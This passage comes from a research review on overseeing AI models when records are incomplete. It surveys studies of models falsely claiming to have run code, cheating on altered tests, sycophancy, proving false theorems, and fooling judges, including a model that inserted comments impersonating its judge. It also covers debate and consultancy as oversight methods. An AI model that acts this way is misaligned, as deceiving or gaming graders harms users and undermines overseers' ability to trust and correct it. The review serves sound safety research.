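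Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the story short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment, where about a third of the prompts had also been cut short.

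Wen's team said that limited information was part of a realistic design. Some overseers do have limited information, but this design makes the experiment poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The result fits better with the narrower idea that a grader without the relevant record can reward only how convincing an answer sounds. Even that is uncertain, because the model lacked the record too and usually couldn't have learned to give the right answer. The programming result is easier to interpret, because the reward was based on only two of 34 tests, so a program could earn it and still be wrong in ways nobody checked.

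### False reports by agents

Agents pose a simpler problem for overseers than stories do, because an agent either ran a piece of code or didn't. In April 2025, the non-profit laboratory Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some, and once said it had done so on its own laptop. When users questioned these claims, it often defended them with more invented details.

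Transluce suggested that training on outcomes might contribute to o3's false reports. It also suggested that o3 no longer had access to its earlier reasoning when a user asked a follow-up question. If so, o3 had no record of what it had done, and some of its false reports were closer to fabrication than to deception.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, and suggests that models may learn to trick fallible graders because success earns a high reward. OpenAI tried to change that incentive. It gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible during training, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In the tests below, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, disabled the browsing tools or put an insurmountable obstacle in a coding task:

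| Share of responses classed as deceptive | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Impossible coding task | 47% | 17% |
| Conversations typical of real use | 4.8% | 2.1% |

The overseer's record is essentially complete in the first three rows because OpenAI created the obstacle and so knew that any claim to have overcome it was false. That knowledge also made it possible to train the behaviour away, because a developer can reward an honest admission only after finding out that the task has failed. The improvement may carry over to failures that nobody arranged, but these three tests don't measure that.

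The last row comes from a monitor that read the models' reasoning. On a separate set of test conversations, 81 percent of the responses it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84 percent of all deceptive responses. The 81 percent figure depends on how common deception is in the test set. It may be lower in ordinary conversations, where most responses are honest and even a low false-alarm rate produces many wrong flags.

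OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further progress. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, misreported its coding work four times as often as Astra and, when its search tool was unavailable, failed to say so ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions meant to prevent it, so the results don't describe ordinary use. The ratios also don't show how much either model improved on GPT-5, because the test conditions may have changed. The card also reports that monitors can learn less from Astra's written reasoning than from Sol's.

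OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* also tests separating the reward for an admission from the reward for the work. The model gives its answer and then writes a separate confession, which graders score only for honesty. Admitting to a shortcut in the confession doesn't reduce the reward for the answer, so in the incentive model an admission no longer has to compete with a successful lie. But somebody still has to judge whether the confession is honest, and an overseer with no record of the action may again reward whatever sounds plausible.

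### Telling deception from error

A model can make a false report without intending to deceive. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude models in the AI Village, an experiment in which agents pursue open-ended goals, tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained factual errors, hallucinations or possibly lies, depending on the definition. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. An agent trying to deceive charities has no obvious reason to write to addresses that don't exist, so at least part of this looks like fabrication without intent to deceive.

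The definition of deception can greatly change the measured rate. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes adopting a stricter definition for one impossible coding task, after which the rate of covert actions in that task fell from 57 to 2.1 percent.

One solution is to find out what a model believes before deciding whether it has lied. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first ask the model neutral questions to see whether it answers consistently. They then raise the same matter in a situation that pressures the model to say something else, such as writing publicity for a company with an embarrassing secret. They count a statement as a lie only if it contradicts the belief the model expressed in response to the neutral questions. They found that larger models knew more but were not more honest, and that many leading models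 of the time lied frequently under pressure.

This method is particularly useful where the reference record is thin, because an overseer can compare two statements by the same model without knowing which is true. If a model names one village schoolmaster when asked plainly and another when its instructions favour a different family, the overseer has good evidence of dishonesty without checking the parish register. But the method assumes that the neutral answers are sincere, so it would miss a falsehood that training had made the model repeat in every setting. It also can't classify an answer as a lie when the model has no stable belief, which is probably common with obscure facts.

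Confusion about instructions can also look like deception. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson investigated cases where o3 and DeepSeek's R1 appeared to underperform on purpose. After changing the scenario to test other explanations, they concluded that confusion about what the user wanted accounted for nearly all of the behaviour. A commenter on the paper disagreed about o3, citing earlier, more detailed experiments in which its behaviour had depended on the consequences. This matters for training because clearer instructions would fix confusion but not a learned habit of misleading graders.

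### Cheating where automatic tests exist

Programming is a counterexample to the idea that false reports come from gaps in the record, because models misbehave there even though a computer checks everything they do. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests for coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that a program could pass only by violating the instructions. Leading models frequently passed anyway instead of pointing out the conflict, and stronger models often did so more than weaker ones.

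An obvious reply is that tests are an incomplete record of what the user wants. They show whether a program gives certain outputs, but not whether it does what the instructions ask. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, a program could pass the two tests used in the reward and fail the other 32. On this view, the cheating does occur in a gap, between what the tests check and what the user intends.

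The reply is reasonable, but any successful cheating shows that some check was missing. If every such case counts as an incomplete record, no result could ever count against the incentive claim. Researchers can avoid this by deciding before training which claims the grader will be able to settle. If false reports then increase as much among claims the grader can settle as among claims it cannot, the incentive claim is wrong.

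A complete record also has no effect on training if the grader doesn't use it. In SearchQA, the logs recorded the agents' use of the forbidden source, but the reward depended only on the final answer until Li and colleagues added a monitor.

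## How sycophancy varies with whether an answer can be checked

An overseer can check an agent's report against a log if somebody has kept one. But no record could contain the correct answer to many of the questions people ask chatbots, such as whether a woman should leave her husband or how good a first novel is. If graders can reward only what sounds right on these questions, models are likely to be more sycophantic there than on questions with an answer key.

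### Relationships and spirituality

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy in real conversations. The company randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. About 38,000 of these asked what the user should do in their personal life. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of those 38,000, but the rate was 25 percent for conversations about relationships and 38 percent for those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12 percent of the guidance conversations and so about a third of the sycophantic ones. Outside relationships, the rate was about 7 percent.

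To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade the conversations. The grader looked at whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Staff checked a few verdicts by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share.

The grader has no more information about the user's husband than Claude does. It can detect that Claude called him a gaslighter after reading only the user's account, but it can't determine whether he is one. The rates therefore measure unwarranted agreement, not wrong advice. If the grader is stricter about spirituality than finance, that accounts for part of the gap between subjects.

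Answers about relationships and spirituality are hard to check, but these subjects also differ from others in ways that could explain the results. When users discuss a relationship, Claude usually has only one side of the story. Anthropic found that it often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. In spiritual conversations, someone who asks for a tarot reading may expect Claude to play the fortune-teller, and a grader could mark a confident reading as sycophancy when it is closer to fiction.

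Users also push back more often about relationships, in 21 percent of conversations compared with an average of 15 percent on other subjects. The sycophancy rate was 18 percent in conversations with pushback and 9 percent in those without. But the extra pushback explains very little of the gap in sycophancy between relationships and other subjects, which is about 18 percentage points. If pushback adds 9 points on every subject, having it in another 6 percent of conversations adds only about half a point. Part of the link between pushback and sycophancy also comes from the grading criteria, because Claude can fail to keep its position only when a user challenges it.

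The results for ethics don't fit a simple pattern in which sycophancy rises as answers get harder to check. Moral questions are at least as hard to check as questions about relationships. Ethics was one of the nine subjects in the study, but Anthropic names only relationships and spirituality as exceptions to the generally low rates of sycophancy.

### Questions with and without a correct answer

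An experiment can remove some of these differences. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared about 3,000 questions that have a correct answer, mostly from knowledge and mathematics tests, with about 3,000 that don't, such as whether to report a colleague who uses company resources for a personal project.

The researchers asked six models each question neutrally, then again with a hint. The hint favoured an option the model had not chosen, which was also wrong if the question had a correct answer. It came either from the user ("I think the answer is...") or from an unnamed Stanford professor. The models reasoned in writing before answering in some tests and answered directly in others.

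The table shows the share of answers that followed the hint for two of the models. The percentages come from the paper's counts, which leave out some questions, including those where the model switched to a third option.

| Model and hint | Reasoning | Correct answer exists | No correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, user's opinion | No | 3% | 27% |
| o3-mini, user's opinion | Yes | 1% | 13% |
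| o3-mini, professor | No | 14% | 82% |
| o3-mini, professor | Yes | 8% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, user's opinion | No | 7% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, user's opinion | Yes | 11% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, professor | No | 10% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, professor | Yes | 16% | 42% |

The rate was higher for open questions in 22 of 24 such comparisons across the six models. The two exceptions were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2, when the user gave an opinion and the model answered directly. The professor usually influenced the models more than the user did. Reasoning usually made models follow hints less often, but this was not true of Claude.

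The format of the questions probably exaggerates the difference. The paper's examples of open questions all have two options, while its other examples have up to five. With two options, a model that abandons its first choice can only switch to the suggested one, but with five it can also choose one that wasn't suggested.

Written reasoning also helps an overseer less on open questions. When models followed a wrong hint on a question with a correct answer, their reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, before they concluded with the suggested one. Sometimes it contained false facts or calculation errors. On open questions, the typical fault was a one-sided argument. An overseer can find a calculation error by redoing the sum, but a one-sided argument may contain no false statements.

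Feng and colleagues also found that models usually gave way to the user more often when their first answer was wrong. When o3-mini answered directly, it changed 5 percent of its right answers and 13 percent of its wrong ones in response to the user's opinion. Models are likely to be less sure of their wrong answers, so uncertainty may partly explain why they give way. If models are also less sure about open questions, uncertainty may partly explain why they give way more on those too.

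### Giving way with and without certainty

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, designed a test called MUSE to separate uncertainty from social pressure. They used difficult multiple-choice questions about medicine, economics and business, each with ten options. The test works as follows:

1. The model answers the same question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4), with some randomness in its output.
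2. The researchers calculate how much the answers vary.
3. The model gets a version with four options, one of them correct, and picks one.
4. The researchers suggest a fifth option, which is always wrong, and ask the model to choose between it and its first answer.

The measure of variation in the second step is Shannon entropy. If *p* is the share of the answers that went to an option, the entropy is

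*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum covers all the options the model chose. Suppose it picks A 50 times, B 25 times and C 25 times. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If it picks A all 100 times, the entropy is zero, and Guo and colleagues treat the model as fully certain. They call any switching at zero entropy pure sycophancy.

The averages for seven models were:

| Share of questions on which the model switched | Fully certain | Uncertain | Difference in percentage points |
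|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 10.6 |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 10.6 |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 27.5 |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.7 |

The effect of uncertainty varied widely between models. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched answers 7 percent of the time when it was certain and 77 percent when it was uncertain. On business questions, Olmo 3.1 32B switched about 5 percent of the time whether it was certain or not. Models also switched more when the new option was one they had often picked themselves, or when it came from a supposed expert.

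Uncertainty clearly makes models easier to sway. But the average switching rate across all questions was only 2 to 3 points higher than the rate when models were fully certain, partly because they were certain about most questions. By this measure, most of the switching would remain even if models were never unsure.

That conclusion depends on how well the test identifies certainty. Guo and colleagues describe the entropy as covering all ten options, but the model chooses its first answer in the pressure test from only four. If the model had consistently picked a wrong option, that option might be missing from the four and then appear as the new suggestion. If the options were selected at random, this would happen on one in nine of the questions where the model was consistently wrong. The test would then count the model's return to its usual answer as pure sycophancy.

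### When a model should give way

A model that gives way when it is unsure may be doing the right thing. Suppose the 50, 25 and 25 percent in the entropy example are sensible probabilities for A, B and C, and a user suggests B. Users like this one name the right answer 60 percent of the time and each of the wrong ones 20 percent of the time. Multiplying each option's probability by the chance that such a user would suggest B gives

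- 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for A
- 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 for B
- 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 for C

B now has a probability of 0.15/0.30, or 50 percent, and A has fallen to 33 percent, so the model should switch to B. If the model had started with A at 98 percent, A would still be at about 96 percent, and the model should keep its answer. A user who was only guessing would give the model no reason to revise its probabilities.

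MUSE can't detect useful switching, because the new option is always wrong. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both the benefit and the harm. After each answer to a multiple-choice question, the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, and asked whether the model was sure. If *a* is the model's accuracy before the objection, *c* the share of wrong answers it then corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, its accuracy changes by

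(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, initially answered 66.0 percent of the questions correctly. After an objection, when it had room for a full reply, it corrected 43.2 percent of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6 percent of its right ones. The corrections raised its accuracy by 14.7 points and the abandoned answers lowered it by 9.0, for a net gain of 5.7. When Lee cut its replies short, it corrected only 12.3 percent of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly.

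Objections raise a model's accuracy only if it starts below *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons. At Qwen's rates for full replies, that threshold is 76 percent. A more accurate model with the same rates would lose more right answers than it gained. Doubt doesn't explain all of Qwen's yielding, since the model abandoned 11.3 percent of the right answers it had given with at least 90 percent confidence. BASIL, a Bayesian framework by Atwell and colleagues, also suggests that rational updating doesn't fully explain sycophancy.

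When a question has no checkable answer, an overseer can't use accuracy to judge whether a change in Claude's advice was sycophantic, but can still look at what prompted the change. Suppose Claude has advised a user on whether to leave her husband. Claude has a reason to revise its advice if she then says that he has apologised and started therapy, but not if she says only that the advice is disappointing. The overseer can tell these cases apart without knowing whether she should leave.

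### Doubt, open questions and missing records

Guo and colleagues compared questions on which the model was more confident with questions on which it was less confident, and all of them had answers on record. Feng and colleagues compared questions that have a correct answer with questions that don't. Neither study tested sycophancy when a correct answer exists but the overseer can't check it, as with the village schoolmaster's name.

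A model often has no information about what its overseer can look up. The overseer's missing record would therefore affect its answers mainly through training, if graders working under partial observation rewarded agreeable answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, come close to a test of this. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on successive versions of three open models, from the base model to the finished one:

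| Sycophancy rate, base model → finished model | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning right answers on mathematics and medicine | 65.9% → 42.6% | 78.4% → 67.9% | 59.0% → 45.7% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 71.4% → 91.7% | 71.6% → 93.5% | 72.1% → 93.5% |
| Flattering the user in personal and social matters | 41.2% → 74.5% | 52.9% → 86.8% | 47.5% → 74.0% |

In all three models, sycophancy fell on questions that had correct answers and rose on questions that didn't. The incentive claim predicts this pattern, but most of the increase came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any training on people's preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more in these models than graders who reward agreement.

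The comparison is also rough because each row uses a different benchmark, and base models are poor at answering questions in a conversation. The opinion test counts every agreement as sycophancy and has no baseline for what the model would say to a neutral user.

### False theorems

Models can be very sycophantic even when a question has a provable answer. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and altered them to ask for a proof of something false. One original problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. The altered version asks the model to show that the difference is 40, which is wrong. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked all 504 altered problems.

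A response counted as sycophantic if the model failed to notice the error and offered a proof. GPT-5 did this for 29.0 percent of the problems and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70.2 percent. A judge model with access to both versions of each problem classified the responses, and it agreed with human labels 95 percent of the time.

Some of this sycophancy probably comes from failing to detect the error. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted 47.7 percent of the false statements when it couldn't solve the original problem, and 21.5 percent when it could. But Petrov and colleagues also found that telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement first cut its acceptance rate by 34.1 percentage points, so it could often have detected the error by checking.

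A provable answer can still be hard for an overseer to check. Anyone with an answer key can check a number, but checking a long proof takes an expert. Among problems of similar difficulty, most models were more sycophantic on those that required a proof than on those that originally asked only for a final answer, with the gap reaching 22.5 points for Qwen3-235B. This fits the idea that models are more sycophantic when answers are harder to check, but Grok 4 and two DeepSeek models showed the opposite pattern, with a gap of 18.3 points for DeepSeek-V3.1.

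Better mathematical ability did not remove the problem in the models of spring 2026. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar test that used false versions of new research results. GPT-5.5 claimed to prove 28 percent of these false statements, GPT-5.4 62 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 more than 95 percent. GPT-5.4 did this although it had scored 95 percent on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad.

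A model could get a perfect score on either set of false statements by refusing to prove anything. *Euston* (2026) avoids this by mixing 200 false statements with 200 true ones, so a model that always refuses scores 50 percent.

### How wording changes the measured rate

Small differences in wording can affect sycophancy as much as whether a question is checkable or open. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined SycEval, the benchmark behind the first row of Yang and colleagues' results. SycEval had reported that models gave way more when the user objected before the model answered than when the user objected afterwards. But in the two mildest versions of the test, only the early objection named a particular answer.

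Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, a late objection that also names an answer. Across five tests, responses followed the user 14 to 49 percentage points more often when the objection named an answer. When both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five tests.

The position of a formatting instruction also mattered. When the researchers moved the instruction to reply with a single letter from the objection to the question, one small Qwen model gave in to the objection 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. Its wording also changed slightly, but that alone would not obviously push two models in opposite directions.

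The audit covers only small open models. They gave way to objections of every strength, so the audit doesn't cast doubt on whether sycophancy exists. But it does make comparing rates between studies unsafe, because a gap between a mathematics benchmark and an opinion benchmark could come from how each one words the user's view. A test with an answer key also can't replace a test without one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) gave a model several personas and found that a persona's tendency to change factual answers under pressure did not necessarily predict how favourably it judged users' work.

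### Training with written principles

Developers may be able to reduce sycophancy on open questions without an answer key. After its study of guidance conversations, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships, using the kinds of pushback that had led Claude to give in. During training, Claude produced two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Such a grader can identify from the text alone a response that confidently judges the user's partner without hearing the partner's side, even without information about who was at fault.

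Anthropic then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Each new model had to continue from the earlier model's replies as if they were its own, which makes it harder to change direction. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and it was also less sycophantic across the other subjects.

Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement, because many other things changed between the two models. The choice of conversations may also have favoured the newer model, since its predecessors had already failed in them. Claude models graded both the training and the conversations Anthropic studied, so any flattery they all overlook could survive the training without appearing in the results.

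## Whether debate and other assisted oversight can replace missing records

When an overseer can't tell whether an answer is right, a second AI system may be able to point out its errors. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker overseers reliably judge stronger models, usually with help from other strong models.

Suppose the history teacher doesn't know when the town's mill burned down. If one model argues for 1887 and another for 1891, and one of them cites a page of a newspaper, the teacher only has to read that page.

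| Method | What goes in | What the judge sees | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | A question and two opposing answers | Arguments from two models, each defending one answer | A verdict for one answer |
| Consultancy | A question and one answer, which may be wrong | Arguments from one model, which the judge can often question | A verdict for or against that answer |
| Critique | An answer that a model has already written | The answer and another model's objections | A verdict on the answer |
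| Weak-to-strong training | Questions for a weak model to label | The questions alone | A strong model trained on the weak model's labels |

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a comparison for debate, and usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure as consultancy, since one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

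Earlier studies found that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, but the critiques also describe flaws that don't exist. The judge then has to check both the original work and the critique for fabrication.

Weak-to-strong training gives the judge no help. Burns and colleagues showed that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than those labels, because it already knows a good deal about the subject and random labelling mistakes form no pattern for it to copy. But it can learn consistent mistakes. If the weak model accepts every plausible name for a village schoolmaster, the strong model may learn that plausible names are right. Judges without a reference answer tend to make this kind of mistake, so the method is least reassuring where the record is missing.

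### A hidden story and verified quotations

The best-known success for debate comes from an experiment in which the judges couldn't read the source. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used hard questions about science-fiction stories, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters had the full story, but the judge saw only three rounds of argument, with at most 900 words in total.

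The debaters could quote from the story. A program marked each quotation as verified if its words matched the text, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | about 93% | about 89% (from an earlier study) |

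For model judges, debate closed about three fifths of the accuracy gap between guessing and reading the story. Human judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. The verdicts they gave with at least 75 percent confidence covered 65 percent of the questions and were 94 percent accurate.

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and choosing the most convincing. The judge's accuracy rose with more persuasive debaters and fell with more persuasive consultants. In a debate, a misleading quotation does less damage because the opponent can quote the paragraph that follows it.

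The judges' record was complete in one sense, because the story contained every answer and a program checked each verified quotation against it, but the judges couldn't read the whole story. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can supply verified evidence. Without it, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different plot, and the judge would have no way to find out. When people chose the wrong answer even with verified quotations, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

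### Problems that the judge can see in full

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether the benefit extends beyond tasks with hidden texts. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, with Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge and debaters had the same information.

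When the article was hidden from the judges, all but the weakest were more accurate with debate than alone, though they did better still when given the article. When nothing was hidden, the benefit mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 gained slightly from debate and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear change. The weakest judge did worse with debate than alone, as did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged debates between copies of itself. Much of the earlier gain therefore seems to have come from debaters giving the judge evidence it lacked.

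Debate still beat consultancy in all nine tasks, but consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would choose itself. Judges were about as likely to accept its wrong answers as its right ones. In the corresponding form of debate, judges rejected wrong answers much more often but accepted somewhat fewer right ones.

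A judge can be accurate without overseeing anything. If a consultant chooses the right answer 90 percent of the time, a judge that always agrees will be right 90 percent of the time too. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, therefore measure how much a method rewards a model for arguing for the truth. Their agent score difference is

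log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after a model has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after a model has argued for it. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. A judge that believes every argument scores zero, because the two probabilities are equal.

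For their results they used a version of the measure with a maximum of 2. On 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the averages were:

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.28 to 0.37 |

In this version, the score is 4*p* − 2 for both the judge alone and debates in which both sides argue at once, where *p* is the average probability that the judge gives the right answer. Debate therefore raised that probability slightly, from about 81 to about 85 percent. The low score for consultancy is more striking, since it suggests that questioning a persuasive model can leave a weak judge worse off than not consulting it.

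### When a critic helps

Debate with newer models has produced larger gains on problems where nothing is hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports an experiment in which one model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic (another copy of the model) could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its own solution without a critic.

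The researchers scored the judge's verdicts with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. They also read samples of the correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself.

| Model and judge | Gain from adding a critic, in points | Judge did its own check, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
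| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt, and the last two results are indistinguishable from zero. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't say which condition matters more.

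In programming, a good objection can help a judge that couldn't have solved the problem, because the critic can name an input on which the program gives the wrong output and the judge can work through that one case. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than from further rounds of argument.

Debate may not be the best format for every judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their differences step by step instead of trying to win. For one pair of advisers, this method beat debate by 6.3 percent on average with the weakest judges, but did 2.8 to 3.7 percent worse than debate with stronger ones.

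### Judges who have only their own knowledge

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The judges had no verified quotations from a hidden text, and the statements were not problems they could work out. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

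Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate. Among those who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which could easily be chance. So debate can help even when judges have nothing to look up. But the debate group began below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so part of its gain could have come from people abandoning false beliefs and guessing instead. Its final accuracy was also far below the 88 percent that human judges reached with verified quotations, although the questions and models differed.

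Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

Of the eight model judges that started without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly after reading a debate, from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent after reading the same kind of debate.

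The judge's prior belief about the model also matters. In most consultancy experiments, judges know the consultant may be arguing for a wrong answer, whereas real users more often have a model that is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recreated that situation by telling people the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and the model's initial answer was right on three quarters of them.

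In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent after they talked to the model, but they would have reached 75 percent by accepting its initial answers. Showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not raise accuracy overall.

In the second study, 106 people spent about 20 minutes per question researching GPT-4's answers online. Their confidence in the answers rose, even when the answers were wrong, and it also rose in a group offered a $15 bonus for each correct verdict. They were right 74 percent of the time, or 73 percent when GPT-4 also suggested what to look up. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73 percent, and two of them beat all 106 participants.

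Access to a record may not be enough if the judge has already seen the model's answer. A judge who expects the model to be right can find a page that supports one of its minor claims and take it as support for the model's conclusion.

### Training models to win

All these experiments used debate to judge finished models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) instead used the verdicts as training rewards. One Gemini model learned both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker Gemini model, which stayed fixed during training, was the judge.

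Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model maintained its accuracy. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the reward came from the answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap in peak accuracy between training with the weak judge alone and training with the answer key.

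When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. The judge had a complete record, the solution itself, but didn't use it to check the quotations. A program like the one Khan and colleagues used could have caught the false ones. Letting the first model reply to the critic brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge.

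In early tests without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections even as the model's answers improved.

Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions also made no lasting difference, because the critic earned points only when the judge rejected a solution. When the researchers instead used the answer key to reward a critic for persuading the judge of the truth, the critic learned slowly. A separate test showed that the model could tell right solutions from wrong ones, so its main difficulty was convincing the judge.

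### Overseers that fall further behind

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and estimates how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. It measures general ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A 400-point gap means that the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven.

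At that gap, the estimated success rate was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia (a party game about finding hidden opponents), 10.0 percent for detecting hidden flaws in code and 9.4 percent for a war game. These figures assume that oversight can proceed in stages, with a trusted model checking a stronger one, which then checks the next. All four rates fell further for stronger systems.

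Debate's lead is encouraging, but part of it may come from questions the judges could answer anyway. Recchia and colleagues point out that the difficulty of the debate questions stayed constant in this study. Stronger judges may have been right more often because they already knew more of the answers, rather than because they evaluated arguments better. A fixed set of questions also can't show what happens when stronger systems take on harder problems, which is when people would most need the help.

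### What an argument has to end in

The results fit together if assisted oversight works in the following way:

1. The judge faces a claim that is too large or too obscure to check directly.
2. The models' arguments break it into smaller claims, and their disagreement shows which of these matter.
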